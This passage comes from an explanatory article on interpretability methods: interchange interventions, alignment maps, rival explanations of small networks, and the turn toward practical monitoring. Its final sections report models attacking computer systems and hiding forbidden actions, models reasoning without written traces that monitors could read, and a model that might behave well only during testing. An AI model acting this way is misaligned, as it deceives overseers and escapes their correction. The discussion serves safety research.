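The full test requires the swap to give the predicted output for every pair of runs. The 1,000 possible inputs make a million pairs, which a computer can easily check. For larger tasks, researchers sample pairs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps that give the predicted output.

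A swap provides evidence about whether the network uses the information at L, which reading the activity alone doesn't. A researcher might be able to train a classifier to read z from the activity at L even if the network never uses the information about z there. If the network uses L only for x + y, the output after a swap still depends on the z from the original run.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not every", and a logical algorithm supplied the right answers. A network based on BERT, an early transformer, got 88 per cent of a difficult test set right, and interchange interventions showed that its internal steps partly matched the algorithm's. An older recurrent network got only 46 per cent right and showed no such match.

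Such partial matches are common enough to need their own methods. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates this with the addition task, testing a trained GPT-2 against separate algorithms, one for each pair of numbers it might add first.

Networks also tend to spread a quantity over many neurons. Suppose one neuron holds p + q and another holds p − q. Swapping the first neuron's value changes both p and q. To swap p alone, a researcher has to convert the two values into p and q, replace p, and convert back. Researchers call this conversion an alignment map. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, such as both pairs matching. Researchers couldn't align the expected algorithm with separate groups of neurons, but they could once they rotated the coordinates of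 a layer's activity.

### Too many explanations

More than one explanation can pass such tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links inputs to outputs. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 still gave the right answer every time. They then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

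Méloux and colleagues also started from the algorithm instead of the circuit. A network could compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", for example, or as "a without b, or b without a". They tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions and found 159 perfect matches between an algorithm and the network's neurons, including some for each algorithm.

The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

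XOR may exaggerate the problem. It has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so a circuit needs to get very few answers right. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, which suggests that more demanding behaviour rules some out. But the problem remained in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different, but say that anyone who thinks so has to show why.

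The circuit test is also weak because it compares only outputs. A circuit that works with the rest of the network removed may not be what the intact network uses. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for having one extra node.

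They also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions. If they predict different results for an intervention that someone wants to make, the network's owner can try it and see which explanation was right. A neuroscientist may have to wait years to run the equivalent experiment.

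### When the map does the work

Another problem is that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that performs it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They assumed that there are countably many inputs, that every layer keeps enough information to distinguish them, that some activity in each layer can produce any given output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps.

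The addition example roughly shows why this is possible. Suppose a network adds y and z first, but its activity differs for every input. A complicated enough map can identify x, y and z from the activity, compute x + y, and output the result as a value to swap. After the swap, the reverse map only has to produce some activity that makes the network output the required total. The network then passes the test for adding x and y first, even though only the map computed x + y.

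Sutter and colleagues showed that researchers can find such maps in practice. They used the task that DistilGPT-2 failed, in which a model must name the person who receives the drink, and tested an algorithm that works out the order of the names before choosing one. With a flexible map, the algorithm reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent on language models with random weights. These untrained models had no mechanism for choosing the right name, so the score must have come from the map. Encoding models have a similar problem when part of the score that researchers credit to the features comes from a flexible readout.

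The maps did much worse on test sentences with names that weren't in the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't guarantee that a map will work on new inputs, and suggest that generalisation should be crucial to these analyses.

Geiger, Harding and Icard build their reply on this point. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that a map can align with it, because the map shows how to control the network. But they argue that a good explanation should also help predict what the network will do in new situations. For example, if a child uses a general method to tell whether two pairs of shapes or faces show the same relation, she should be able to do the same with arrows. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which internal variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle altered versions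 of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

This is a good reply to the theorem, but it makes the explanation depend on which new inputs researchers try. Many researchers also use only linear maps, which can compute less on their own. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, a map made it appear that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps limited to rotations missed meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexibility, but more flexible linear maps were more likely to find false ones. No single class of maps is therefore safe for every task, and researchers have to check each apparent pathway.

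### From evidence to a mechanism

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed a set of principles for moving from such results to claims about mechanisms. They noticed that researchers who study AI networks were repeating steps that neuroscientists had already gone through, such as finding a unit that responds to faces and treating it as the explanation of face recognition. They divide the work into five questions, and add that every answer depends partly on how researchers make their measurements:

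- Is the behaviour best described in terms of single neurons, features, circuits or patterns across a population?
- Does the network use the information that a researcher can read from its activity?
- What operation does a part perform, beyond making some difference to the output?
- How do the parts depend on one another?
- What stays the same in other conditions or in other networks?

Decoding information from a system's activity doesn't show that the system uses it. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models also encode grammatical properties they don't need for their task.

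An experiment on mice illustrates the fourth question. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons in both halves of a motor area stay active. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly returned to its previous pattern. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. Each half can evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which the researchers could discover only by comparing the two interventions.

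Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. In such cases, a description of the algorithm will apply to more models and stages of training than a list of attention heads.

These principles might not have singled out one of Méloux and colleagues' explanations, because they don't specify how much evidence is enough. They are more useful for identifying what a result doesn't establish. For example, if the network could no longer add with L switched off, that would show that L matters for addition, but not that it holds x + y.

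### Which purposes need a mechanism

Many tools are useful as long as they predict reliably. For example, a monitor that uses a network's internal activity to warn of likely misbehaviour can work even if nobody knows how the misbehaviour arises.

Several leading interpretability researchers now prioritize such practical work. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring its progress on them. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand fully how neural networks work by breaking them into interpretable components. It now focuses on research that should help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing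 models' cognition at different levels of detail.

Lindsey's reasons are largely practical. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. Developers may also become less able to catch such behaviour by reading what a model writes, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The team therefore wants to monitor internal activity, which it can do without a complete account of the network.

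A predictive tool becomes less trustworthy once people act on what it measures. The Transmitter gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine but can also cause headaches. A program might use patients' headaches to predict whether their Parkinson's symptoms will ease. If the patients then took a painkiller for the headaches, the prediction would fail even though the L-DOPA was still working. Similarly, if a developer trained a network until its monitor stopped giving warnings, she might have removed only the signal that the monitor relied on. She would need to understand something about the mechanism to tell whether she had removed the cause.

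Investigating a past incident also requires some knowledge of the mechanism, because investigators need to find out what led the model to act as it did. So even the practical programme Lindsey describes has to make claims about mechanisms. But these claims can be limited to one event and a few possible causes, and investigators can test them by changing the prompt or the model's internal activity and running the model again.

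The strongest case for a more complete understanding comes from situations that nobody has tested. Suppose a developer tries a million randomly chosen requests and finds no dangerous response. If the true rate were 3 in a million, she would still have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. At that rate, a service that answers a billion similar requests a day could produce 3,000 dangerous responses. Her test also tells her little about different kinds of requests, such as those an attacker designs. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safety measures aren't robust to sophisticated failures such as deception, where a model might behave well only during testing.

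Knowing the mechanism could let her extend her assurance to untested requests, but only if she knows that her description holds for them too. In the addition example, a million swaps cover every possible case. For a language model, researchers can check a description on only a tiny fraction of inputs, and Friedman and colleagues' simplified networks show that a description can fit familiar inputs and fail on new ones. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. To give a guarantee, a researcher would have to prove a limit on how far the network can depart from the description over a whole class of inputs. None of the methods described so far provides such a limit for a large language model. Lindsey's team already uses tools that translate internal activity into text as a basis for monitoring models in use, but doesn't yet consider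 them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
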